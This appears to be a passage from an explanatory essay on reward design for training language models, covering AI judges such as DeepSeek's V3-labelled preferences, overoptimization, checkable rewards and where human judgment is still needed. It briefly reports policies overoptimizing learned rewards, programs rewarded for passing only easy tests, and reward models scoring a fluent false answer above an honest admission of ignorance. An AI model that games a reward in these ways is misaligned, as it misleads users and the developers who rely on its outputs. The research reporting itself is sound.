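Where no program can check an answer, a developer can still avoid paying human raters by using a language model as the judge. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by its earlier model, V3. V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

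AI feedback removes the limit on quantity, but quantity wasn't the main obstacle to further gains. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues, a model produced all the labels at almost no cost per comparison, and the policies still overoptimized or showed diminishing returns. DeepSeek used its AI-trained reward for only 400 steps to limit overoptimization.

An AI judge also passes its mistakes on to the model trained on its feedback, so Reflection kept checking Beam's judge against human judgments. AI feedback therefore works best for applying standards people have already set, for instance in a rubric, to more answers, and for qualities such as tone that a model can judge from the text alone.

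An AI judge is much more dependable when the task has a known solution, because checking whether an answer matches that solution is easier than deciding whether a claim is true. This probably explains why ByteDance's model-based reward lasted about 700 steps longer on such tasks.

### Where people still have to judge

Checkable rewards cover only problems whose answers someone can specify in advance. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on such problems and found its abilities limited in writing and in answering open questions. Someone also has to decide what a good test includes, because the quality of a check depends on what it covers. Wen and colleagues found this when they rewarded programs for passing only the easiest tests.

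In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable for judgments that people make easily but would struggle to write as rules for a program, such as whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. They did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgment.

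One of their tests shows why. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. The better one was an admission of not knowing the answer. The other was fluent and detailed, but gave the number of electors as 270 and the number of votes needed to win as 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. Their reward models scored the false reply much higher. A developer who knows the right numbers can correct this with a simple check, without more comparisons.

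Many important questions combine facts that can be checked with judgments that depend on people's values. A developer can use known answers to reward a model for getting the facts right in medical advice, but how much risk a patient should accept depends on what the patient values. The reward for that part still has to come from people, so developers can safely optimize a policy against it only up to a point.
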